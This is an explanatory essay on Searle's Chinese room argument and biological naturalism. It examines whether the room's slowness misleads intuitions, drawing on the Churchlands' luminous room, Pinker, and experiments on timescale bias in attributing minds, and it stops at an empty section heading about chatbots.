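# Biological naturalism, simulation versus duplication, and the speed reply to the Chinese room

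## What are the Chinese room and biological naturalism?

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about whether running a computer program could be enough to have a mind. Biological naturalism is a theory of what produces minds. Both come from John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. He died on September 17, 2025, according to Kuhn's tribute, *John Searle (1932-2025)* (2025). He was 93, according to Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025).

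Searle used the Chinese room to argue against the view that a mind is a kind of program. His own view, biological naturalism, is that brains produce minds through their physical workings, and that a computer model of those workings need not produce a mind. If he was right, a computer simulating a brain may have no experience, whether it runs slowly or at a thousand times the brain's normal pace. Some of his critics think the room's slowness explains why the argument seemed convincing.

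### The room

Searle's original target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who in the 1970s wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Any reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, even though the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could print the same answer because it stored an outline (a "script") of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories.

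Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested these claims by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory described. He imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and is not confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. They then give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns answers, and the English rules the program. After a while, he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody who reads his answers can tell them from a native speaker's.

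The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers by understanding them. Searle left this detail out when he retold the story in 1990, which is unfortunate because it lets us compare two performances by the same person. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, while the Chinese is to him "just so many meaningless squiggles". Searle reasons that the man has everything a computer running the program has and still understands nothing of the Chinese, so the computer understands nothing either.

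The idea of a person carrying out a program by hand predates Searle's argument by decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing wrote a chess program in the 1940s for what he called a paper machine, a person who follows written steps and need not know chess. Searle's contribution was to put himself in that person's place and report what he understood.

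Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view he was attacking, that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, the claim that computers are useful for studying minds, as they are for studying the weather or the economy. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), written for *Scientific American*, he stressed how bold strong AI is. Its defenders hold that a suitably programmed computer must think, not just that it might, because there is nothing more to thinking than running the program. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and Searle offered the room as one.

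In 2002, the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt conceded that Searle had refuted the thesis that any program able to pass for human in conversation necessarily understands. But they defended the weaker thesis that some programmed computers do understand, and argued that the Chinese room does not refute it.

Searle's 1980 paper concerns understanding and, more broadly, intentionality, which is the way a belief or a desire is about something. It does not directly concern experience, such as the feeling of pain or the look of red, though people now use the Chinese room to argue about experience too. By 2010 Searle was describing the conclusion as one about consciousness as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support that shift, because someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. Conversely, a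 robot might have the awareness of a dog but no grasp of language. Searle linked understanding to consciousness because he took meaning to be something that a conscious subject has. Anyone who cites the room to show that a simulated brain feels nothing needs that link or a separate argument.

### The three-premise argument

In 1984 Searle restated the case as a short argument, and he used it again, with the premises labelled as axioms, in the 1990 article:

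1. Programs are formal. Rules for handling symbols by their shape define them (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.

Running a program is therefore not sufficient for having a mind. The room supports the third premise because the man has all the syntax and still does not understand the Chinese.

It is less clear how much support the third premise needs, because Searle described it in more than one way. He wrote that the room "demonstrated" it. He also wrote that at one level it is true by definition, and later in the same article he called it a logical truth. A setup that distorts our verdict about the man weakens the argument if the premise rests on that verdict, but not if the premise is a logical truth that the room only illustrates.

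Searle also had an argument that depends less on the verdict. Suppose the man gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for moves in a chess game, while someone looking in through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the symbols determines which of them is right, or whether the Chinese reading is any better. This argument does not depend on how the man feels about his work or how long it takes him.

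Critics have challenged the first premise at least as strongly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf causes nothing. A program running on a machine is not pure syntax, because the machine is a physical system whose transistors change one another's states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

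Searle had already granted that hardware has physical powers, but said that a defender of strong AI cannot appeal to them, because on that view any hardware that can run the program will do. One could run the same program on water pipes, or on a computer built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If a particular machine had a mind because of its physics, the program would not be what gave it one.

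Searle's critics can reply that a running program does fix something physical, namely which states of the machine cause which others, and that they think a mind consists in exactly this organisation. The three premises make a good case that meaning does not come from symbols considered in the abstract, but they leave open the main dispute, which is whether meaning could come from the organised activity of a machine. Searle's answer to that depends on what he thought brains do.

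### Biological naturalism in Searle's terms

Searle began from what he regarded as a plain fact: "Brains cause minds." His example was thirst. A peptide called angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, neurons there fire, and the firing causes at least certain kinds of thirst. As far as anyone knows, Searle wrote, every mental event has a cause of this sort, including memories of childhood and thoughts about mathematical theorems.

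In a BBC radio lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984), Searle added that the mental processes caused by the behaviour of the brain's elements also exist in the structure those elements make up. On this view, the mind is a feature of the brain at a larger scale than the single neuron, and there is no second substance for the brain to interact with. Searle still regarded consciousness as real. According to Closer To Truth's *Searle's Biological Naturalism*, he held that conscious states cannot be reduced to neurons or anything else, because they exist only from the first-person point of view, whereas anyone can observe the neurons that cause them.

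Searle argued that anything other than a brain that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He used "causal powers" to mean what a physical system can bring about because of its physical make-up. He compared this to an electric motor, which needs at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. The motor can still have a different design. He also concluded that artificial brains would have to duplicate the relevant powers of real ones and could not do so just by running a program.

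The claim about equal powers is weaker than it sounds. Searle called it a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce minds. "Equal" means only that anything else that causes minds shares the brain's power to do so. The claim does not specify any ingredients, such as particular chemicals or electrical fields. The contentious part is Searle's conclusion that programs do not supply this power, which he based on the Chinese room and the three premises.

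Searle sometimes said which features of the brain he expected to produce consciousness. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he proposed that variable rates of neuron firing in different neural architectures cause all the variety of conscious life. He presented this as a causal hypothesis, and his argument against strong AI does not depend on it.

### Did he say that only neurons will do?

Searle repeatedly denied thinking that machines could never be conscious, though many people take that idea from the Chinese room. When he died, Semafor described the thought experiment as an argument that AI could never be conscious. In his view, human beings are machines, and they think. He allowed in 1980 that Martians might have minds even though their brains were made of different stuff. He called this "an empirical question", like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry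 out photosynthesis. He also said that a man-made machine could think, provided that its builders duplicated the causes of thought.

Some people at Berkeley objected to Searle that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes matter, and that this would be artificial intelligence too. Searle did not dispute the prediction. His only complaint was that it changed the subject, since the claim he had set out to refute was about programs. Ten years later he wrote that whether a thinking machine could be made out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes was "up for grabs". In an interview, *John Searle*, he likewise saw no obstacle in principle to a thinking machine without biological parts. He also did not claim that computers cannot think. Brains think, and on his loose definition a brain is a computer because some program describes what it does.

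The misreading is somewhat understandable. Searle also wrote that the mind is as likely to depend on specific biochemistry as lactation is, and that stones, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff to have intentional states. In 1990 he considered whether his own computers might give off consciousness as they give off heat and a humming noise. He conceded that this was logically possible but thought it was "scientifically" out of the question. So he left open whether silicon could be a suitable material, but was quite sure that his own computers were not conscious. He proposed no test in either article for telling which materials have the right powers. Without some account of those powers, it is hard to see how anyone would answer his empirical question.

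### The rival view and the systems reply

The main alternative to Searle's position is functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, much as people define a doorstop by what it does rather than what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the relevant roles are steps in a computation. On their view, experience depends on the computation a system carries out, whatever the system is made of.

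Functionalism is attractive because it allows that creatures with a very different biology could feel pain. Critics used the same feature to argue against it. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined every citizen of China telephoning others from a call-list, so that the pattern of calls matched the pattern of neurons firing in someone in pain. Functionalists have to either accept that the nation as a whole might be in pain, even if no citizen was, or find something that the telephone network lacks.

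Computational functionalists do not have to treat good answers as proof of a mind. The philosopher Georges Rey argued against Searle that functionalists care how a system arrives at its answers, so a system that merely passes for human in conversation may not qualify as having a mind. A functionalist can therefore agree that Schank's program understood nothing about restaurants and still expect a different program to understand something about them.

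The most common reply to the room, the systems reply, comes from this side. On this view, the man does not understand Chinese, but the larger system does, which includes him, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does every calculation in his head, so that he can even leave the room and work outdoors. Searle argued that the whole system is now inside the man, and since he still does not understand Chinese, neither does the system.

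Block and another philosopher, Cole, thought that the memorised program would be more like a second person in the same head. If someone asked in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies would not describe Searle, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. Searle had already responded to a version of this idea in 1980. He said that the only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem is that the right symbols come out, and whether the right symbols are enough is the point in dispute. By the same standard, we would have to say that his stomach understands, since we can also describe a stomach as processing information.

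Searle was right that fluent answers alone do not establish a second mind. But he claimed to have refuted the systems reply, so he needed to show that there is no second mind, and the man's ignorance does not show this. The memorising variant answers the crude version of the systems reply, in which the room and its furniture do the understanding, but it is much weaker against the version in which one head contains two minds.

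### Where speed comes in

Searle stipulates that the man's answers read like a native speaker's, but he never mentions how long the man takes to produce one. In 1990 he extended the argument to networks of simple units that work in parallel, as neurons do, by imagining a hall full of English speakers who each act as one unit. He argued that a single processor can perform any computation that such a network can, one step at a time, so if the lone man does not understand Chinese by doing the computation, the hall does not either. The man would take longer than the hall to do the same computation, and the argument works only if the extra time makes no difference.

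Several critics think that speed does make a difference, an objection known as the speed reply. In its debunking form, the objection is that we fail to recognise understanding in such a slow room because we are used to understanding that happens quickly. Similarly, someone who waved a magnet by hand and saw no glow might wrongly decide that light has nothing to do with magnetism. In its constitutive form, which Dennett defended, the objection is that a system too slow to cope with its surroundings lacks intelligence, however good its answers eventually are. Memorising the rules does not answer either form, because a man who calculates in his head is still far slower than a Chinese speaker.

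Speed also raises a separate question about how much experience a system has. Suppose a brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular brain, gets through 1,000 seconds of brain activity in each second of clock time. If experience depends only on the computation, there is at least a prima facie case that each hour of clock time contains 1,000 hours of experience. If Searle is right and the hardware lacks the brain's causal powers, the emulation has no experience at any speed. A machine that had those powers and worked faster than a brain would be a harder case for him, because biological naturalism as he stated it does not settle how much experience a faster cause produces.

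Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Someone can accept that slowness distorts our judgement of the room and still think, for other reasons, that no emulation feels anything. It is also possible to find the speed reply worthless, accept computational functionalism on different grounds, and expect the fast emulation to experience a thousand hours in a single morning.

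## Does the room seem mindless only because it is so slow?

The debunking form of the speed reply is an explanation of why so many people agree with Searle about the room. If the explanation is right, they would agree with him whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese, so their agreement tells us very little. It can be set out in four steps:

1. People conclude that nothing in the room understands Chinese because of how the room strikes them when they picture it.
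2. The room they picture works far more slowly than a Chinese speaker thinks.
3. People are used to understanding that happens quickly, and would fail to recognise it in something so slow even if it were there.
4. So the way the room strikes them is no evidence that nothing in it understands Chinese.

Philosophers call this kind of argument "debunking" because it attacks the source of a belief and leaves open whether the belief is true.

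Searle argues first that the man does not understand Chinese, and then that nothing else in the room does either. The speed reply cannot undermine the first step, because the man does not know which symbol means "hamburger" and still would not know if he worked a billion times faster. It can challenge only the second step, so anyone who uses the speed reply in this form needs something like the systems reply as well.

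The debunking form also conflicts with the constitutive form. If a system as slow as the room lacks a mind, as Dennett argued in 1987, then people who see no mind in it are right, and there is no error to debunk. The debunking form requires that a very slow system could understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Maudlin concluded in 1989 that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness.

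### How slow would the room be?

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett made an early estimate in their commentary on Searle's paper, which they reprinted in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). They reckoned that working through any AI program of the time by hand, in as much detail as the computer does, would take days, if not weeks or months. At one step a second without a break, a person would complete about 600,000 steps in a week and about 8 million in three months, which is the scale of a program like Schank's.

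A similar figure comes from "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the room's forerunners. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium each do a small calculation on binary numbers and pass the result to another student. They take four hours to translate one sentence from Portuguese into Russian. If each student did one calculation a second, together they did about 20 million, which would have taken one student almost eight months.

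A program that could pass for a native speaker would be much bigger. One way to estimate its size is to suppose that the man is simulating a brain. Dennett cited a figure from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski of 10^15 operations a second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so at one operation a second the man needs

10^15 ÷ (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^7 years,

or about 32 million years for each second of brain activity. If a Chinese speaker would have paused for two seconds before answering, the room's pause lasts almost as long as the time since the dinosaurs died out.

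This estimate depends on what counts as an "operation". If the man needs a hundred steps of arithmetic to simulate one operation, he takes a hundred times longer than estimated. If only a hundredth of the brain's activity matters to the conversation, he takes a hundredth of the time.

The other way is to suppose that he is running a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training has fixed. For each token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the man needs

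(2 × 70 × 10^9) ÷ (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 4,400 years

per token. A reply of twenty tokens takes about 89,000 years, and before he can start on it he has to put the question through the model too, at about the same cost per token.

That calculation assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many models do not. It leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier text. It also assumes that a model of this size is good enough to pass as a native speaker, and that a person can multiply two multi-digit numbers in one second, which most people can't. At ten seconds per operation, each token takes 44,000 years.

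The two methods give very different answers, because a person speaks only a few words a second and, on the brain estimate, the man would take 32 million years to work through that second. The difference hardly matters for the speed reply, since on either estimate he would die before finishing the first word.

An anonymous blog post, *The problems with the Chinese room argument*, makes a similar calculation. It estimates that an answer would need at least hundreds of billions of instructions and that a billion would take about 30 years, and concludes that the reply would take centuries if not millennia. Even 100 billion instructions would take about 3,200 years, so "centuries" is too low. The post also considers giving the man higher-level instructions, which might cut the number of steps by a factor of 10 or even 100. That would reduce the 3,200 years to between 32 and 320, but the man would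 then be contributing more of his own intelligence, and the example depends on his contributing none that matters.

### Slowness or size?

Hofstadter and Dennett mention how long the work would take, but they think the room seems mindless mainly because Searle switches programs. In their view, he first asks readers to imagine a man stepping through an existing program, then moves to one that passes the Turing test (Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if its conversation passes for a person's) "without so much as a passing mention" of the difference. Readers keep picturing a man with a manageable pile of paper, when the pile would contain millions or billions of pages densely covered with symbols. Anyone who kept that in mind, they argue, would see that nearly all of the understanding must lie in the symbols on paper and practically none in the man.

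They call a story of this kind an "intuition pump", Dennett's term for one that magnifies a single aspect of an issue and pushes the reader towards a conclusion. They compare writing one to setting the knobs on a machine. The author chooses, for example, what the simulation is made of (neurons, water pipes, paper) and how finely it copies the brain. Different choices may produce different verdicts on what is supposed to be the same question.

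This debunking argument differs slightly from the one that opened this section. The second step of that argument is that people picture a very slow room. Hofstadter and Dennett think that people have not noticed how long the work would take, and so picture a small room that one person could operate without much trouble. The blog post's author makes the same complaint, and thinks that readers imagine a procedure of a few dozen or perhaps a few hundred steps.

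The author also replies to a commenter who says that we can grant the man enormous speed. Speed matters, the author says, because the thought experiment rests on intuition. In the author's view, a computer mind seems obviously absurd if it amounts to following written procedures, but much less obviously so if the procedures take centuries. So thinking about the slowness makes Searle's conclusion less convincing to this reader, whereas the third step of the debunking argument needs slowness to make it more convincing. Readers may react differently, but critics who agree that the room's speed misleads us disagree about the direction in which it does so, and settling that takes experiments.

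The point about size did not persuade Searle. He and Dennett argued about it in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, after Searle had complained that *The Mind's I* misquoted him. The book quoted him as writing "a few slips of paper" where he had written "bits of paper", and it repeated the mistake five times. Searle thought the error mattered because his critics were accusing him of overlooking how large the program would be, and he had always assumed it would fill a very large number of bits of paper. Dennett apologised for the misquotation but denied that it mattered. He suggested thinking of the system as a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

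Searle replied that even a system as big as the Library of Congress cannot attach meaning to its symbols. He did not think speed would help either. Dennett reported that Searle had accepted in conversation that a contraption of beer cans, "suitably sped up", could control a human body in everything it does. Searle still denied that such a machine need have any mental states. He compared the case to a steam locomotive and an electric one, which can pull the same train equally fast by different means.

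So Searle was applying his third premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, to the whole system, and he, at least, did not believe he was reacting to a picture of something small or slow. The debunkers can reply that most people accept the premise because of the room, and would have been less ready to accept it if they had pictured the room properly.

### The luminous room

The best-known example in this debate is about light. It comes from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland of the University of California, San Diego, whose article appeared alongside Searle's in the January 1990 issue of *Scientific American*. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, imagine an opponent of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light is made of electromagnetic waves. The opponent copies the form of Searle's argument:

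1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.

The opponent concludes that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. To support the third premise, the opponent describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. On Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is pitch-black.

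The magnet does send out waves, and their frequency is the number of times a second that the man's hand goes up and down, say two. The human eye responds to frequencies between roughly 4 × 10^14 and 7.5 × 10^14 cycles a second, so his hand is too slow by a factor of between 200 and 375 trillion, which the Churchlands round up to 10^15. Since the waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, each one is 150,000 kilometres long, while a wave of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The man's waves are also extremely weak. Maxwell's theory therefore predicts that nobody will see anything in this room, so the darkness does not count against the theory.

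In the story, though, Maxwell has trouble convincing anyone. If he complains that the magnet is moving too slowly, his opponent answers that frequency is irrelevant, because the room already contains everything the theory requires for light. If he says the room is full of light too feeble to see, people laugh at him. The Churchlands think he can only insist that the third premise is false and begs the question, that the room shows nothing about light either way, and that further research is needed to settle whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does.

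The Churchlands object mainly that Searle has no right to his third premise, because nobody yet knows enough about meaning and understanding to rule out, from how a system looks, that manipulating symbols could produce them. They think his argument exploits this ignorance. They agree with him that the room does not understand Chinese. They mention the temptation to complain that it would compute "with absurd slowness", but they give Searle's answer that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker, and they take the complaint no further.

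Their historical examples fit that reading. The philosopher George Berkeley could not see how compression waves in air could be sound. William Blake and Johann Wolfgang von Goethe could not conceive how small particles could be light, and some people in the twentieth century still could not imagine how inanimate matter, however organised, could be alive. People failed to see these connections because they lacked a theory that explained them, and none of the phenomena was especially slow.

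The Churchlands think speed matters, but for engineering reasons. By the late 1970s, researchers who programmed computers to recognise objects were finding that realistic results took far longer than a real visual system needs, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. The Churchlands concluded that machines which apply rules to symbols step by step have the wrong architecture for such tasks, and that the brain performs better because it does many things at once. They based their doubt that classical AI would produce a thinking machine on failures like this one, not on how mindless the Chinese room seems.

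### Pinker's version

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker adapted the luminous room into an argument about speed. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that the magnet slows the waves to a range in which "we humans no longer see them as light". He argues that if we trusted our intuitions about the slow waves, we would wrongly conclude that rapid waves cannot be light either. He says Searle has likewise slowed the mental computations until we no longer think of them as understanding, since understanding is ordinarily much faster.

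Pinker's claim goes further than the Churchlands' and is easier to test. If people misjudge the room because it is slow, speeding it up should make it seem more like something that understands, whereas people who misjudge it because they do not know what understanding consists of could do so at any speed.

There are reasons to doubt that slowness is the whole explanation. Gottfried Leibniz had a similar reaction to a machine that he did not describe as slow. In the *Monadology*, he imagined a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged with its proportions unchanged until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that could explain a perception.

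The "Chinese gym", a hall full of people that Searle imagined in 1990, is another awkward case for Pinker. The Churchlands pointed out that using one person for each neuron and one child to carry messages along each connection would take at least 10^14 people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. If each did one operation a second, the work divided evenly and messages arrived instantly, they would complete 10^15 operations in ten seconds. The man in the room, working alone, would need 32 million years. In this idealised gym, a Chinese speaker's two-second pause becomes twenty seconds, which is slow for a conversation but not too slow for us to recognise as thinking. Searle thought it just as obvious that nobody and nothing in the gym understands Chinese. The Churchlands disagreed, and said we should assume by default that a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain" thinks.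 But a twenty-second delay can hardly explain why a reader would share Searle's reaction to the gym.

A thought experiment by Cole suggests another source of error. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and fully aware of what it was doing, and argued that the neurons would find it implausible that together they produced a mind that understood English. They would be wrong, even though they were working at the normal speed of a brain. Their mistake comes from seeing only their own small part of the work, and the man in the room is in much the same position. This is still a debunking argument, and I think a better one than Pinker's, but it doesn't rely on speed.

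Pinker also argued that Searle was merely exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use unless certain stereotypical conditions hold, and that nothing of scientific importance depended on it. This does not fit well with Pinker's point about speed. If quickness is one of those conditions, then people who refuse to apply the word to the room are using English correctly, and slowness has not misled them. The psychologist Howard Gardner made a similar observation about the word but sided with Searle, because he thought that calling what happens in the room "understanding" stretched the word too far.

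Pinker could reply that the room has everything that matters in a Chinese speaker's understanding, whatever we call it. This reply depends on his further claim that the brain's causal powers lie in patterns of connection that carry out the right information processing, and Searle denied that claim.

### Searle's answer

Searle replied to the luminous room in the same issue of *Scientific American*. He said that an analogy proves nothing until the two cases are shown to be alike, and he thought that these were not. The explanation of light is "a causal story right down to the ground". Electromagnetic radiation is a physical phenomenon, and physicists could investigate what it does. Formal symbols, he argued, have no physical powers. As a symbol, a 0 or a 1 can only bring about the next step of the program when the machine is running. Research into the physics of 0s and 1s would not help, because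 their only relevant properties are abstract ones that we already know.

Searle then argued that if the Churchlands treated the program as purely formal, it would have no physical powers, and nothing in the Chinese room would correspond to the waves. If they instead meant the physical activity of the machine running the program, he agreed that the analogy with light would be real, but said that this would not help strong AI, which holds that the machine's physics is irrelevant.

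This answer does not involve frequency. That is fair as a reply to the Churchlands, who had not relied on it. The same answer would apply to Pinker, because if symbols have no power to produce understanding, shuffling them faster will not give them that power.

But the choice leaves out the organisation of the machine's activity, which is what functionalists care about. A queue holds people up whether it consists of cars or shoppers, and the delay is real even though no particular material is needed to produce it. If understanding is like that, defenders of strong AI can appeal to the effects of a running program without appealing to silicon. Searle would deny that understanding is like that. He may be right, but he assumes it in his answer to the luminous room without showing it.

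The Churchlands' analogy would also beg the question if they used it to argue that computation does produce understanding, because it would assume that computation is related to understanding as waves are to light. They use it to show that a room can look dark even when the theory under attack is true, which requires only that computation might be related to understanding in this way. Searle rejected even that possibility, because he regarded his third premise as a logical truth. If it is one, it does not matter how well people judge the room.

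### Where the comparison with light breaks down

Maxwell had positive evidence for his theory. The waves in his equations travelled at close to the measured speed of light, and physicists later used instruments to detect electromagnetic waves that no eye can see. Nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting understanding. The obvious test is whether the answers make sense. The room passes that test by stipulation, but Searle denied that passing it was enough to show understanding.

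Searle made the same complaint when he and Dennett resumed their dispute in The New York Review of Books, after his review of November 1995. He wrote that Dennett's 1987 chapter on the room assumed that a system which behaves as if it had mental states must have them. The complaint is reasonable against someone who says that the room understands because its answers are good. It does not apply to the debunking form of the speed reply, which makes no claim about what good answers prove.

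The comparison is also ambiguous about speed. The room with the magnet contains no light in the everyday sense of what we see by, only in the broad sense that covers all electromagnetic radiation. If understanding is like light in the everyday sense, then a process that is too slow isn't understanding, just as radio waves aren't light, and the person who sees no understanding in the Chinese room is not mistaken. Pinker needs understanding to be like light in the broad sense. Computational functionalists have a reason to agree with him, since a program goes through the same steps in the same order whether it runs slowly or quickly. But this reason comes from their theory of mind, and the comparison with the magnet gives it no further support.

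Even if the debunking form worked perfectly, it would only remove the room as evidence against strong AI. It would not support strong AI, just as the dark room with the magnet does not support Maxwell's theory. According to strong AI, anything running the right program must understand, and the failure of one counterexample does not establish that. The Churchlands rejected Searle's argument, but they agreed with him that the room does not understand Chinese and thought that classical AI had poor prospects.

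## Do people deny minds to things that move or answer slowly?

The third step of the debunking argument is the psychological claim that people fail to recognise understanding when it happens slowly. Psychologists have tested a similar claim about movement. Dennett suggested in 1996 that people see minds most readily in things that move at about human speed, and Morewedge, Preston and Wegner reported four studies of this idea in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007). Their introduction gives the example of a plant turning towards the light. It moves so slowly that few people would credit it with a mind, but in a time-lapse film it might seem to want the sun.

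### Sloths, robots and a purple blob

In the first study, 240 students and passers-by each rated ten or eleven targets from a list of 22 that included animals, plants and a rock. They marked how fast each target moves on one line and how much it appears to have a mind on another. People attributed less mind to targets whose speed was further from a human's, with average correlations of −0.50, −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups tested. Among the animals alone, a curve that peaked in the middle of the speed range explained 37% of the variation in mind ratings, compared with 6% for a straight line. Brain weight did not predict the ratings.

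This is weak evidence by itself, because people already have opinions about dogs and houseflies that may have nothing to do with speed. So in the other three studies, Morewedge and colleagues varied the speed themselves.

Sixty-three students watched nine short films of robots, moving shapes and action figures. Each film ran at one of three speeds. The medium speed matched a human stride, the slow versions ran at 0.07 to 0.45 times that speed, and the fast ones ran at 2.5 to 8 times that speed. The students rated how conscious and intelligent each thing seemed, how intentional its behaviour was and how much it thought about what it was doing. Ratings were highest at medium speed and lowest at the fast speed. Speed explained roughly 15% of the variation in ratings.

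In the third study, forty-nine students watched pedestrians on a city street, the first of whom walked at 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 metres a second. The students rated those who walked at the average speed as the most competent, the most intelligent and the most likely to have a mind, and this time they rated the slow walkers lowest.

In the fourth study, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street. The blob moved identically in every version, but the cartoon people around it moved at the blob's speed, a third of that speed or 3.3 times that speed. The students attributed more mind to the blob when the people matched its speed. The effect was small (about 4% of the variation) and only just at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

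The blob result matters most for the speed reply, although the effect was small. The blob did exactly the same things each time, so the difference in ratings cannot reflect anything about the blob. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that guessing at another creature's thoughts is mainly useful when it moves at our own pace. Nobody can outrun or catch something much faster, and something much slower is easy to avoid without knowing what it wants. If people's habits of seeing minds developed for this reason, people would fail to see a mind in something slow whether or not it was thinking, and the debunking argument depends on that.

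### Do people just like normal walkers better?

"Competent" and "intelligent" are compliments, so the students may just have thought better of people who walked normally. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect raises people's ratings of unrelated qualities. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) found a way to separate the two explanations. (Preston had also worked on the 2007 studies.) Scheming and planning both require a mind. If walking at an average pace makes people seem to have more mind, they should seem better at both, but if it only makes them more likeable, they should seem less given to scheming.

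Hernandez and colleagues used videos of pedestrians from the earlier research, with walking speeds of about 1, 3.2 and 5 miles an hour. They showed them to 51 students in a pilot study and 96 in the main study. The students rated each walker from 1 to 7 on traits that included good and bad ones:

| Ratings | Slow | Average | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study, positive traits | 4.22 | 4.89 | 4.68 |
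| Pilot study, negative traits | 4.67 | 4.34 | 4.69 |
| Pilot study, "conscious" only | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| Main study, positive traits | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Main study, negative traits | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |

Negative traits showed the opposite pattern, as the halo explanation predicts. Slow walkers seemed lonelier and more nervous than average-speed walkers, and fast walkers seemed more irritable and scheming. In the main study, the students also said how positive they felt about each walker. This feeling accounted for 63% of the link between abnormal speed and negative traits, but only 22% of the link with positive traits, so liking may not fully explain the ratings. The unexplained part is not large, though, since average-speed walkers scored less than 0.2 of a point higher than slow ones on the four positive traits that involve thinking (clever, creative, imaginative and smart).

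The ratings for "conscious" hardly change with speed, but presumably none of the students doubted that the pedestrians were conscious. This limits what the result can show about the Chinese room, because speed could still influence people who are unsure whether something has a mind at all. Hernandez and colleagues also tested only human targets, and they say that their explanation may not extend to the robots and the blob.

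Zhuzha (2011) raised a further doubt about the pedestrians in an undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*. The slow and fast walkers in the 2007 films moved at speeds that people almost never use in the street, and may have stood out among the other pedestrians. Zhuzha filmed people walking alone at 3.9, 4.7 and 5.7 kilometres an hour, all within the normal range, and asked 64 students to rate them on 19 mental capacities. The average ratings were 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7. These figures show no sign of an effect, though with only about twenty students for each speed, the study could easily have missed a small one.

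The same students also rated a typical slow walker and a typical fast walker without seeing either, and they rated the slow one as having less mind, by an average of 0.36 points. Slowness therefore lowered their ratings of people they imagined but not of people they watched. This could matter for the Chinese room, which everybody has to imagine. Alternatively, answering both questions in one session may have drawn the students' attention to the contrast.

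For human walkers, the timescale bias looks mostly like a reaction to people who seem odd. The robots and action figures provide better evidence that people see less of a mind in things because they are slow, and the blob provides some support.

### From pedestrians to the Chinese room

The slowest film ran at about a fourteenth of normal speed, whereas a man simulating a brain by hand would be about 10^15 times slower than the brain. Even if the bias is real, nobody knows whether it keeps growing over that range or levels off.

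The room is also slow in a different way from a slow pedestrian. The man reads, writes and turns pages at an ordinary human pace, and readers readily credit him with a mind, but the conversation in Chinese is very slow. The 2007 studies varied how fast a body moved when observers could see only its outside. In the Chinese room, the reader sees the inner workings and must judge whether they amount to a second mind that has no body of its own.

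A biased judgement can still be true. In the first study, the rock received 13 out of 115 for movement and 6 out of 115 for mind. If people deny the rock a mind partly because it is still, they are still right that it has none. The fourth study can show that people rate the blob inconsistently, but not which rating is correct. A similar result for the Chinese room would also leave open which judgement is correct.

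### Chatbots that pause before answering

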